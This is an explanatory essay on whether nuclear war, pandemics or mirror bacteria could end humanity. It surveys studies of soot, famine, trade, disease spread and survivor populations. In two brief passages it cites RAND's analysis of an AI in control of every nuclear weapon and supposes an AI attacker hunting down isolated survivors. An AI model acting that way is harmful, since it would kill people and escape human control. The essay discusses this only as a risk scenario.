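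### The same soot, very different death tolls

In the smallest of these wars, the world has 13.5 percent more calories available than in 2010 because people eat half of the animal feed. Yet 255 million people go hungry because food no longer crosses borders. Xia and colleagues also calculated that if trade stopped in an ordinary year, without a war, domestic production could support 94.8 percent of people, leaving about 350 million without food. The deaths in the smallest war are therefore due much more to the assumed end of trade than to the cold.

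Farmers' decisions about livestock can affect the food supply as much as the weather does. With 16 million tonnes of soot, the food available to people in the United States falls by 46 percent if livestock still get their usual share of the crops. If people eat half of that share instead, the fall is less than 1 percent.

The gap is widest with 47 million tonnes of soot. The table shows 2.5 billion people without food, but the same harvest could feed everyone if people ate all the crops now grown for animals, households wasted nothing, and countries shared the food equally. Xia and colleagues don't expect such equal sharing, and point out that more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, even though the world produced more than enough food. The climate and crop losses are the same with or without these changes, so a model of soot and crops can't determine where between zero and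 2.5 billion the death toll would fall.

With 150 million tonnes of soot, using the harvest better helps much less. If people ate everything that households now throw away, the number without food would fall only from 5.3 billion to 5.1 billion. In the United States, food supplies fall by about 99 percent whether or not people eat the animal feed, because hardly any feed grows.

The number of survivors still depends on how food is distributed. The world's food supply falls by 77 percent in this case, from 2,855 kcal per person per day to about 650. If everyone received an equal share, nobody would have enough to live on for long, but more than 1.3 billion people could survive if some received enough and others received nothing.

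The study leaves out several things that would worsen the food shortage, including killing frosts, the loss of pollinating insects, extra ultraviolet light, and damage to roads and fertiliser factories. It also leaves out things that would ease the shortage, such as hardier crops, new kinds of food, and the fall in demand as people die. It is hard to say which group of omissions matters more. Xia and colleagues write that economic models will be necessary to understand the effects of trade and local distribution.

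### How much soot would there be?

The estimates in the table are only as reliable as their soot scenarios, which come from earlier papers led by Brian Toon, a co-author of the 2022 study. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory predicted that burning cities would produce and spread less soot, with milder effects on the climate. If they are right, a war between India and Pakistan could cause much less cooling than Xia and colleagues assumed for the same number of weapons.

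Much of the disagreement is about fire. Nobody has a good inventory of what would burn in a modern city, and the fires of the Second World War may be a poor guide because building materials and city layouts have changed. According to the National Academies, researchers also do not understand well how rubble burns compared with standing buildings. Two other major unknowns are how much of the rising soot would be washed out by rain, and the ratio of black carbon, which absorbs sunlight strongly, to other carbon in the smoke. This ratio affects how high the smoke rises, because dark particles warm the air around them.

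Large forest fires offer some evidence for the more pessimistic side. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, rose further as the sun heated it, and stayed there for many months. Xia and colleagues say this makes them more confident in their simulations. But those fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war in the table, and forests burn differently from cities, so the fires don't show how much soot a burning city would send up.

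The amount of soot also depends on which war is modelled. The 150-million-tonne case assumes 4,400 explosions over cities, whereas the largest of the four scenarios that the National Academies propose for future modelling has 2,000 warheads. The committee also thinks a country is more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it, and it wants researchers to include military targets outside cities. However, soot would not necessarily fall in proportion to the number of weapons. In the table, doubling the number of 100-kiloton weapons from 250 to 500 increases the soot by only about a quarter, presumably because the first weapons hit the places with the most to burn.

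The dispute remains open. Shortly before the Academies' review appeared in June 2025, Robock (2025) again warned in *Earth in Flames*, a book written with Toon, that nuclear winter could bring people a fate like that of the dinosaurs. The Academies urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Their committee did no modelling and did not link any scenario to a particular outcome. It recommended that different research groups run their models on the same cases and compare the results. Four months after the review, Ross (2025) still described scientists as divided in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*

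This dispute could matter as much to the death toll as the assumptions about food do. It matters less to the risk of extinction, because even the high estimate of soot leaves enough food for more than a billion people. If Reisner and colleagues are right, more people would survive.

### Models that let people respond

A food shortage raises prices, and high prices change what people do. Farmers may plant more or switch crops, and livestock owners may sell animals they can no longer afford to feed. Poor families may be unable to buy food even when the shops have some. Hochman and colleagues studied such responses in *Economic incentives modify agricultural impacts of nuclear war* (2022). Xia and colleagues cite that paper when they say that adaptation by farmers could reduce the harm. But Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (2025), cite it for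 the result that even a smaller nuclear war could disrupt world trade through a massive spike in food prices.

Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, looked for ways to feed the world after an abrupt loss of sunlight. Most of them work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a non-profit that researches emergency food supplies. They held the physical disaster constant in every run, with 150 million tonnes of soot and the crop losses from Xia and colleagues. Their model calculated month by month how best to use the available food over ten years.

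If trade stopped and nobody adapted, there would be enough food in the worst month for only 15 percent of people. The table shows how this share changes as people take further measures, with each row adding to the one above.

| Measures taken | Needs met without food trade | Needs met with food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste, and most animal feed and biofuel crops redirected to people | 29% | 52% |
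| Rationing of stored food, and people's needs before animals' and biofuels' | 51% | 69% |
| Large-scale production of foods that need less warmth or sunlight | 68% | 109% |

In a world of eight billion people, 15 percent means 1.2 billion people have enough to eat, and more than 100 percent means everyone does. The two most ambitious measures, trade and the new foods, work better together. Adding the new foods raises the share by 17 percentage points without trade and by 40 points with it. Trade lets countries that can produce a surplus feed those that can't, and it can supply food sooner. Nigeria, for example, would run short within the first six months, before the new foods were available in quantity.

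Those new foods include seaweed, greenhouse crops, sugar from wood in converted paper mills, and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas. Farmers in the tropics would also grow potatoes, sugar beet and other crops that tolerate cold. The seaweed farms alone would need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times the output in 2016. Rivers and colleagues think the plan would require $30 million to $300 million of research and pilot projects before the disaster.

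The simpler measures also depend on people. The model assumes that food waste falls because world food prices triple. It also redirects animal feed to people, but Rivers and colleagues acknowledge that this might not be profitable in the first 6 to 12 months, so governments might have to require it by law. There is some precedent in the Second World War, when British farmers switched from livestock and cash crops to staples, and rationing improved the diet of the poorest people. But Britain still had a working government and some imports.

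The model leaves out conflict, food riots, hoarding, mass migration and economic collapse, as well as trade in seeds and fertiliser. Rivers and colleagues therefore say that their percentages are probably upper bounds on how many people would survive. Their study shows what a well-organised world could do, but gives little evidence of how likely people are to organise so well.

Trade is the most doubtful of the measures. Several countries banned food exports during the price rises of 2007 and 2008, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, all of which were mild shocks compared with a nuclear war. Rivers and colleagues expect most food trade to stop after such a war unless governments have agreed beforehand to keep it going.

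Even without export bans, countries would have much less food to trade. Jehn and colleagues modelled trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans as a network of countries, and cut each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest. With 37 million tonnes of soot, most countries lost between 50 and 100 percent of their food imports, mainly because of the cold in Russia, Canada and the United States, which are now among the largest exporters. Australia was the only major wheat exporter left, so an export ban there could effectively have ended the world's wheat trade. Rice trade fell less, because India is the leading exporter and would stay fairly warm.

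The model cuts exports in proportion to the harvest, which is probably too optimistic. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of grain, eats 80 and exports 20. If its harvest falls by 30 percent, it exports 14 tonnes in the model and keeps 56. A real government would probably keep all 70 tonnes, which is still less than the 80 its people usually eat. The model can't represent this because it has no prices or policies. It also can't add new trade routes, such as shipments of seaweed from countries with long coastlines, which are part of what Rivers and colleagues hope for.

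In the 150-million-tonne case, Jehn and colleagues found that imports would almost disappear for most countries. To meet everyone's needs, people would have to keep today's trade open, build new food industries within months, and sell the output to countries that had never bought it before.

### Why some people would probably survive

RAND concluded that even an AI in control of every nuclear weapon would probably fail to kill everyone, and Vermeer gave three reasons for this in Scientific American. People are too numerous and scattered for the more than 12,000 existing warheads to hit them all. The warheads are also too few to make all the world's farmland radioactive. And even explosions over the places with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

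The first reason is the most secure, because it depends mainly on the number of weapons and where people live. In the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, the explosions themselves kill about 5 percent of the population. The second reason is harder to check against the other studies, because the National Academies excluded fallout from their review and Xia and colleagues did not model it. The comparison with the asteroid is reassuring only if people could have survived that impact, as Salotti argues they could. All three reasons also depend on the present size of arsenals. The world had more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and a much larger build-up could change the answer.

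The studies of famine also support RAND's conclusion. If Rivers and colleagues' bleakest case is right, 1.2 billion people would have enough food. Rodriguez begins to think extinction more likely than not when only about 80,000 people are left. To reduce the population that far, the factors the model leaves out, such as war, disease and the breakdown of transport, would have to kill all but one in 15,000 of the 1.2 billion. They might kill most of them. A social model could show whether 100 million or a billion would survive, but either number is far from extinction.

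The remaining food would also be in widely separated places. With 150 million tonnes of soot, India still has about a third of its usual calories. Australia does better than almost anywhere because its people eat a lot of wheat, which would grow there about as well as before or better. That result may be too hopeful, because the crop model treats all wheat as spring wheat, although winter wheat faces more cold, and Xia and colleagues expect refugees to arrive from Asia. But the claim that someone survives does not depend on Australia alone. For everyone to die, food supplies or social order would have to fail completely in every region that could still grow crops, and among isolated groups elsewhere.

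Estimating how many people would die in a nuclear war therefore requires a social model, but the claim that some would survive depends much less on one. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors describe two nuclear wars, one in which the cold kills everyone and one in which survivors never rebuild. The first looks unlikely on this evidence. The second is harder to judge because Xia and colleagues' climate simulations end after 15 years, Rivers and colleagues' food model ends after ten, and neither includes the institutions that survivors would need to rebuild.

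## Pandemics and the people they do not reach

A pandemic would kill some of the people it infected. Others would die because too many workers were sick, dead or afraid to leave home, even though the climate, soil and power stations would be undamaged. To cause extinction directly, a disease would have to reach almost every community on Earth, including those that had cut themselves off to avoid it. The number of survivors therefore depends on how people behave as well as on biology.

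### Survivors among the exposed and the isolated

A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that even a few thousand survivors might eventually revive the species. RAND's team still considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat because it thought lethality could come close to 100 percent. The team saw the main remaining obstacle to extinction as some communities isolating themselves.

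A short formula combines lethality and isolation. Let *N* be the world's population, *h* the share of people so isolated that the disease never reaches them, and *f* the share of everyone else who die of it. Then

survivors = *N*[*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)]

Here *Nh* people survive because the disease never reaches them, and another *N*(1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) survive even though it reaches them. The table applies the formula to a world of 8.2 billion people. The isolated shares and lethalities are illustrative, not estimates for any real disease.

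| Isolated share (*h*) | Lethality among the exposed (*f*) | Isolated survivors | Exposed survivors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0 | 820,000 | 820,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.99% | 8.2 million | 819,000 | 9.0 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 8.2 million | 0 | 8.2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 820,000 | 820,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 82,000 | 0 | 82,000 |

Once a disease kills almost everyone it reaches, the number of survivors depends much more on how many people it reaches than on any further increase in lethality. If it kills 99.99 percent of those it reaches and one person in a thousand is isolated from it, about nine in ten survivors are isolated people. Raising the lethality to 100 percent then reduces the number of survivors by only 9 percent, whereas reducing the isolated share tenfold cuts it by more than 80 percent.

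With less deadly diseases, most survivors would be people who had been exposed. If a disease killed 30 percent of the people exposed to it, 5.7 billion of them would survive, and a few million isolated people would hardly change the total. Isolated people make up most of the survivors only when *h* is larger than about 1 − *f*.

Even if the disease killed everyone it reached, the number of survivors would approach Rodriguez's upper threshold of 80,000 only if the isolated share of the population fell to about 1 in 100,000. Whether the remaining groups could last is a separate question.

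A few communities are already isolated, but *h* would depend mainly on how many others cut themselves off in time. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre cites the relative success of island border controls during COVID-19 as a precedent. It adds that if a disease arrived before the border closed, the country might need stay-at-home orders to eliminate it.

### Fixed and changing contact rates

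The standard model of an epidemic divides people into those who can still catch the disease (*S*), those who are infectious (*I*), and those who have recovered or died. In a population of *N*, the number of new infections per day is

*βSI*/*N*

where *β* is the number of people each infectious person would infect per day if everyone else could still catch the disease. If people are infectious for 1/*γ* days on average, each early case causes *R*₀ = *β*/*γ* others. The outbreak grows if *R*₀ is above 1, and later shrinks as infectious people meet fewer and fewer people who can still catch the disease. If survivors become immune, the share of people who ever catch it, *z*, is the solution of

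*z* = 1 − *e*^(−*R*₀*z*)

where *e* is again the mathematical constant 2.718. Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, give an *R*₀ of about 2.79 for the original strain of the COVID-19 virus and 3.5 to 6 for smallpox. With a value of 2.79, 92 percent of people would eventually catch the disease, and with a value of 6, 99.75 percent would. The rest escape by luck. The model mixes everyone together, so a remote island is no safer than a city.

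If everyone who catches the disease dies and the living keep meeting as many people a day as before, the model ends in extinction whenever *R*₀ is above 1. The ratio of infectious to healthy people rises at the constant rate *β* − *γ*, so the disease eventually reaches everybody. This happens only because the model assumes that healthy people keep mixing as usual while almost everyone around them is dying.

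Modellers can correct this in two ways. They can split the population into groups with few or no contacts between them, which allows some groups to escape. They can also let contact rates change as people react to the danger. One simple version is

*β* = *β*₀/(1 + *kD*)

where *β*₀ is the normal rate, *D* is the number of recent deaths and *k* measures how strongly people respond. As deaths rise, people stay at home and the outbreak slows. If they relax when deaths fall, it may return in waves. To stop an outbreak from growing at the start, people must reduce their contacts by a share of 1 − 1/*R*₀, which is 64 percent when *R*₀ is 2.79 and 83 percent when it is 6.

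Economics can help explain how strongly people respond, because staying at home costs them income. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its economic output during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. People facing a disease hundreds of times deadlier would presumably give up much more. But we have no comparable modern pandemic from which to estimate *k*, and people can't reduce their contacts to zero for long if they depend on others for food.

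### When essential workers stop working

Fear of infection can save lives by keeping people apart, but it can also shut down the services they need to stay at home. Gopal and colleagues call this a "Wildfire" pandemic, in which a visibly deadly and very contagious disease causes social collapse by interrupting food, water, power and law enforcement.

During a lockdown, most people stay at home while essential workers keep these services running. Many of those workers have no better protection than an N95 mask. These masks are designed to block 95 percent of particles, but Gopal and colleagues cite tests in which they blocked only 79 to 90 percent of coronavirus particles when people wore them correctly, and 57 to 86 percent when they wore them loosely. Some workers would die or become too ill to work, and others would refuse to risk infecting their families. Households that ran out of food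 or water would then have to go out to find more, which would spread the disease further and make more workers stay away.

Workers' beliefs about the danger could matter as much as the danger itself. If misinformation kept workers at home, services could fail even when the real risk of infection was low or cases had begun to decline. A model of the disease alone would miss this, because those workers would not appear among the sick or the dead.

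Vaccines would probably arrive too late to prevent widespread infection in a fast-spreading pandemic. According to Gopal and colleagues, it took 586 days to develop COVID-19 vaccines and deliver them to a billion people. The later Omicron variant infected about a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of its discovery. The United States aims to make vaccines widely available to its residents within 130 days of identifying a new pandemic agent, which would still be too slow for a disease that spread like Omicron.

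In a "Stealth" pandemic, the infection would seem mild or cause no symptoms, and severe illness would begin only years later, after most people had caught it. In the model with changing contact rates, *D* would stay at zero while the disease spread, so people would not change their behaviour. Only those who were isolated for other reasons would avoid infection. Scientists might recognise the danger early, but Gopal and colleagues doubt that governments would take costly measures while nobody was in hospital. They are also unsure whether people who learned that they were likely to fall ill would work together or give up. The hope of a treatment could be critical to keeping order.

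Both scenarios are about collapse, and neither explains how the last survivors would die. Gopal and colleagues use an estimate that 3 billion people would starve without the workers who make and distribute fertiliser, but that would still leave billions alive. The isolated share *h* is also much smaller than the share of people who stay at home, because it includes only people who can feed themselves until the danger has passed. A household that needs regular deliveries does not count as isolated.

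Gopal and colleagues argue that societies will collapse if "too many" essential workers die or refuse to work, but they do not say how many that is, so it is hard to judge how likely such a collapse would be. The threshold would depend on the size of stocks, how easily other people could do the work, and whether soldiers or volunteers could take over. Forecasting a collapse would require modelling these factors.

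Preparation could also change the outcome. Gopal and colleagues want essential workers to have much better protective equipment, so that other people can stay safely at home until there is enough equipment for everyone. *Developing back up plans to protect vital sectors in catastrophic pandemics* suggests giving workplaces cleaner air and different shifts, providing safe housing on site, and supporting workers who are poor or otherwise vulnerable. It also recommends planning how to meet people's basic needs if infrastructure fails anyway. These measures would save lives even if they did not make the disease itself less deadly.

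### The Americas after 1492

The epidemics that followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas are probably the best-documented case of a population losing most of its members to disease without dying out. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (2019), Koch, Brierley and colleagues combined 119 published regional estimates and calculated that about 60.5 million people lived in the Americas in 1492. By 1600, about 6 million were left, a loss of 90 percent. A summary by members of the same team, *European colonisation of the Americas might have caused global cooling* (World Economic Forum, 2019), puts the deaths at 56 million, around 10 percent of the world's population at the time.

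No single disease did this. Smallpox, measles, influenza and other infections arrived one after another, among people who had never met them before. Koch and colleagues say that a new disease of this kind often killed about 30 percent of a population. If eight such diseases each killed 30 percent of the people still alive, the share left would be

0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percent. Later generations became immune to most of these diseases by catching them in childhood, which helps explain why the losses eventually slowed.

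The diseases were also deadlier because Europeans waged war on indigenous communities, enslaved people and forced others to move. When many adults were ill at once, nobody harvested the crops or nursed the sick, so some people who might have recovered died of hunger or neglect. Birth rates fell too. People fleeing along trade routes probably carried infections to places that Europeans had not yet reached. Low genetic diversity may have made the population more vulnerable, but Koch and colleagues report no evidence that it caused the higher death rates. The lethality *f* in the survivor formula therefore depends partly on social conditions, since the same infection can kill more people in a society under attack.

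Central Mexico may have lost as much as 87 percent of its people within 50 years, while parts of coastal Peru lost only about 10 percent at first. Koch and colleagues take such differences as evidence for waves of local epidemics rather than one outbreak across the continent. Some peoples nearly disappeared. The Xinguano, in what is now Brazil, had once occupied thousands of towns, but about 500 remained when researchers first surveyed them fully in the 1950s.

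The 90 percent figure is uncertain. Nobody counted the population before the epidemics, and published estimates of the loss range from 40 to 95 percent. Koch and colleagues found only seven regional estimates of how many people were left in the first half of the 1600s. The figure also covers a century of births, wars and repeated epidemics, so it doesn't measure the lethality of any one disease.

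These epidemics show that a population can lose even 90 percent of its people without going extinct. They are weaker evidence about a disease that kills 99.99 percent of the people it reaches. In a world of 8.2 billion, a 90 percent loss would leave 820 million people alive, a thousand times as many as a 99.99 percent loss would. The epidemics also do not show how survivors would manage alone, because the rest of the world was still populated and colonial governments soon ruled many of the survivors.

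### Mirror bacteria and the limits of isolation

Isolation works best against a danger that ends. A disease that passes only between people dies out when there is no one new for it to infect, and a community that has kept itself apart can then end its isolation. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, describe an organism that might never go away.

Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and Adamala and colleagues think nobody will be able to for at least a decade.

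Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because their molecules fit poorly with those of ordinary life. As the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala puts it in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, "My left glove won't fit my right hand." Immune systems often recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to mirror bacteria. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. Adamala and colleagues can't rule out lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

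The J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genomics research centre, says that the warning's 38 authors work in nine countries and include leading experts in immunology, ecology and plant disease. Some had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most at first doubted that the risks were serious. That makes the warning more credible, but the evidence is still indirect. For example, experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibody production, but nobody has observed a living mirror bacterium in an animal or a field.

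If mirror bacteria persisted in soil and water, isolated people would face the danger again every year. Suppose a share *q* of the remaining isolated people lose their protection each year. After *t* years, ignoring births and other deaths, the number still protected would be

*Nh*(1 − *q*)^*t*

If 8.2 million people were isolated, as in the earlier illustration, a loss of 1 percent a year would leave about 3 million protected after a century. A loss of 5 percent a year would leave about 49,000, which is below Rodriguez's upper threshold. These values of *q* are invented, but they show that the number of people still protected depends heavily on whether the danger ends.

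Damage to crops would make isolation harder still. A remote community can avoid a human disease by growing its own food and turning visitors away. But if the same organism also infected crops and livestock, the community could lose its food supply without any human visitor, and would then have to seek outside help or starve. One organism would defeat both its isolation and its self-sufficiency, and might do the same to many other communities. The survivor formula does not account for this common-cause failure if *h* stays fixed.

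Adamala and colleagues think that countermeasures such as mirror antibiotics and resistant crops could not stop mirror bacteria from spreading through the world's ecosystems, though they might give limited local protection. This could be enough to prevent extinction, since only some people have to survive. But those people would need to keep producing medicines and protected food, perhaps for generations, and whether they could do so depends partly on their society.

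Institutions can do much more before anyone creates a mirror bacterium than afterwards. Adamala and colleagues recommend that governments prohibit research aimed at creating one, and that funders refuse to support it, unless strong evidence emerges that mirror life would be safe. They consider even an organism designed to survive only in a laboratory too dangerous, because its safeguards could fail or someone could remove them. They do not want new restrictions on research into mirror molecules, which they think has real benefits for medicine and other uses.

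After the warning, *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) announced meetings for 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in France, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore to examine the findings and discuss ways to prevent the risks. Some of the scientists who issued the warning later repeated, in an article for Think Global Health, that the possible benefits of mirror bacteria do not outweigh the dangers. A voluntary agreement among scientists would help only if the people with the skills and money to make mirror bacteria followed it, so estimating the risk requires a model of research institutions as well as one of bacteria.

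### "Extremely low" or 1 in 30?

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic in the next hundred years at 1 in 30. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), thought the chance of human extinction from biological weapons might be "extremely low". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, quotes this conclusion and notes that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three models to estimate the risk.

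The two judgements may disagree less than they appear to, because Ord also counted unrecoverable collapse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 5 chance of a globally catastrophic engineered pandemic this century. If 1 in 6 such pandemics led to an existential catastrophe of some kind, the total existential risk would be 1 in 30, as Ord estimated. If only 1 in 10,000 led to extinction, the extinction risk would be 1 in 50,000. Someone could accept both figures, but only if they thought nearly all the existential risk came from a collapse with survivors.

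Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that even if the probability of extinction is low, a small reduction in it would be worth a great deal, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. They could therefore agree with Ord that preventing engineered pandemics deserves more money while disagreeing with him about how likely extinction is.

The survivor formula supports a low estimate of extinction risk for diseases that spread only between people, because almost every isolated community would have to fail as well. The support is much weaker for an organism that persists in the environment and destroys crops. The risk could also be higher if an attacker, perhaps an AI system of the kind RAND considered, sought out the communities that had escaped. Ord's figure depends much more on whether a society that had lost most of its people could recover, and neither the formula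 nor the epidemics after 1492 can show whether it could.

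## Whether survivors of a collapse would die out

If a war or a pandemic brought down governments, power grids and food markets everywhere, the survivors would have to find food, avoid killing one another and raise enough children to replace themselves. Humanity would go extinct only if every group of survivors died out, so the risk depends on how many groups there are, how fragile each one is, and whether a single event could end them all.

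### Three cases

Estimates of this risk often start from a study that Rodriguez posted on the EA Forum in 2020. Rodriguez uses "collapse" to mean that nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, water, power, transport and effective government, fail at once and stay down for more than six months. Rodriguez examines whether humanity would then die out within about a generation. The study does not estimate how likely the original catastrophe is or consider extinction after centuries of stagnation.

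Rodriguez defines three cases by their direct damage, so each can represent several hazards. The first resembles a pandemic, the second a nuclear war, and the third a war with both nuclear and biological weapons.

| Direct damage | Survivors at first | Survivors Rodriguez expects to last | Chance of extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of people die, with no major damage to infrastructure or climate | 4 billion | Millions to hundreds of millions | Below 0.01% |
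| 90% die, with major infrastructure damage and severe cooling | 800 million | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | 1% to 10% |
| 99.99% die, with extensive infrastructure damage and temporary climate change | 800,000 | Tens of thousands | 10% to 30% |

Rodriguez gives these chances in words, calling extinction "exceedingly unlikely", "very unlikely" and "fairly unlikely". Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, gives the numbers behind each phrase. One sentence in Rodriguez's study calls extinction fairly likely in the third case. As a commenter pointed out, this is evidently a slip, because it contradicts everything else in the study about that case.

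Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere in the first case, and includes that case mainly for comparison. One commenter doubts a global collapse more strongly, arguing that the survivors could keep the best half of the world's farms, power stations and oil wells running.

### Food, skills and fighting

After a collapse, survivors could live on the supplies left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. Rodriguez calls this time the grace period, a term from *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation by Lewis Dartnell, who helped supervise the study. Billions of people would use up the stocks in several months to a year, while a much smaller population might live on them for a decade. In the third case, even if the catastrophe destroyed 55 percent of supplies, the rest would in theory last at least 50 years, but much of the food would spoil before anyone could eat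 it. The timing of the disaster also matters, because a commenter estimates that the world has only about half as much food in store just before the northern harvest as at the end of the year.

Survivors would need the grace period to learn to feed themselves. Well-equipped people have often failed at this. The more than one hundred men of the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic, where Inuit communities had lived for thousands of years by hunting in ways the explorers had never learned. Rodriguez looked in a best-selling survival guide for the knowledge that would have saved several such expeditions and found almost all of it. This is weak evidence that survivors could learn in time, because hunting seals is much harder than reading about how to do it.

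One to two billion people already live by small-scale farming, which is more reassuring. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could go on farming, at least 50 million people would still know how to grow their own food. The argument is weaker in the third case. If farmers died at the same rate as everyone else, only 100,000 to 200,000 would be left, and if a tenth of those could go on farming, that would be 10,000 to 20,000 people.

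Severe cooling would make survival harder. Rodriguez expects traditional farming to remain possible in parts of the Southern Hemisphere, and cites David Denkenberger, the director of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, who did not expect humanity to fall too low to recover. In a reply to the study, Denkenberger agreed that he did not expect extinction, but called its probability "non-negligible". He added that farmers now grow cold-tolerant crops mostly far from the tropics, so without long-distance cooperation the seeds might never reach the tropical farmers who needed them.

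Radiation would kill many people, but probably not everyone. Rodriguez starts from a 1983 estimate that a 10,000-megaton nuclear war would spread lethal fallout over about 30 percent of the Northern Hemisphere. American and Russian arsenals now hold closer to 2,500 megatons, so Rodriguez scales the figure down to 7.5 percent. Unattended nuclear reactors might also melt down, but some places have few of them. Australia, for example, has only one.

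Rodriguez expects people to fight over supplies. Researchers have found that people mostly cooperate after disasters, but those people could usually count on outside help, which survivors of a worldwide collapse would not have. In the first case, if civilisation did collapse, fighting and hunger might reduce 4 billion survivors to between 10 million and 100 million. Rodriguez thinks most of the violence would end once there were enough supplies for everyone left, because fighting would then be more dangerous than sharing.

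That may be too optimistic about why people fight. Commenters mention revenge, leaders who want more power, and the security dilemma, in which groups that would prefer peace attack first because each fears the other is about to. These are good reasons to expect more deaths but weaker reasons to expect extinction, because people without modern transport would find it hard to reach every other group on Earth.

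Weapons of mass destruction could change that, and it is unclear whether Rodriguez's estimates allow for them. Rodriguez excludes another catastrophe, yet discusses nuclear and biological weapons in the second case and concludes that survivors who could barely feed themselves would be unlikely to use them. One commenter asks whether the estimates assume no war with these weapons or include the chance of one. The commenter roughly accepts the conclusions on the first reading, but would be much less certain of them on the second. Survivors might regain access to the weapons before they had rebuilt treaties, chains of command or police forces. A partial collapse that left some arsenals usable could be more dangerous than a complete one.

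Rodriguez says the work is preliminary. The research on food, water and power in the first case took 5 to 10 hours, that on conflict 1 to 2 hours, and that on whether scattered survivors could find one another about an hour. The supply estimates rely on what Rodriguez calls "particularly poor sources".

Other people have nevertheless used the estimates. Grilo combined them with forecasts of how many people various catastrophes might kill, and calculated a 0.299 percent chance of extinction from nuclear war this century. More than a sixth of that figure comes from wars that kill less than 10 percent of humanity, because Grilo assumed that even a war with few deaths carried some risk of extinction. In a war that also damaged infrastructure and the climate, the assumed risk rose in a straight line from zero with no deaths to about 3 percent with 90 percent dead. Grilo acknowledges that the inputs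 are guesses, and they are too uncertain to justify giving the result to three significant figures.

### How few people are too few?

A minimum viable population is the smallest group with a given chance of surviving for a given time, such as a 95 percent chance of lasting a hundred years. A species has no single minimum viable population, because the number depends on the chance, the period and the dangers the biologist considers.

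Rodriguez puts the minimum viable human population at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Commenters trace the lower figure to Hanson's 2007 paper on social collapse. Hanson noted that groups of about seventy people seem to have colonised Polynesia and the Americas, and assumed that a hundred people living fairly close together would be enough for humanity to recover.

Inbreeding is one danger for such a small group. After a few generations everyone is related, and more children inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. If *N*ₑ is the effective number of people who have children, which is usually well below the total population, average inbreeding after *t* generations is

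*F* = 1 − (1 − 1/(2*N*ₑ))^*t*

With an effective population size (*N*ₑ) of 50, the inbreeding coefficient (*F*) reaches about 10 percent after ten generations, compared with about 6 percent for the child of first cousins. With an *N*ₑ of 500, it reaches only 1 percent. More inbreeding means more disease and more deaths in childhood, but a population can survive it. Rodriguez gives the example of the world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several genetic diseases, but their numbers still grew rapidly.

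A small group can also die out through bad luck in births and deaths. Suppose that each woman has an average of 1.1 daughters who live to have children of their own, and that the number varies randomly from woman to woman. If it follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, the probability *q* that one woman's female line eventually dies out is the smaller solution of

*q* = *e*^(1.1(*q* − 1))

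where *e* is the mathematical constant. The answer is about 0.82. If the lines are independent, a group that starts with *n* women dies out with probability *qⁿ*, which is 14 percent for 10 women and about 1 in 16,000 for 50. So this kind of luck soon stops mattering as groups get larger, provided that the average stays above one. If hunger, disease or despair keeps it at one or below, every group in this model eventually dies out, however large it was at the start.

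Droughts and epidemics threaten even larger groups because they strike everyone at once. Estimates of the population needed to survive are much higher when they include such shocks, or when they require enough genetic variety for a species to adapt over many generations. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin suggested an effective population of 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to preserve variety in the long term. Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007) reviewed estimates for more than 200 species and found a median of about 4,000 individuals. Most of the gap between a hundred and several thousand exists because the estimates measure different things. None is based on observations of people trying to rebuild after a collapse. People can store food and travel to find partners, but they also depend on skills that a small group may forget.

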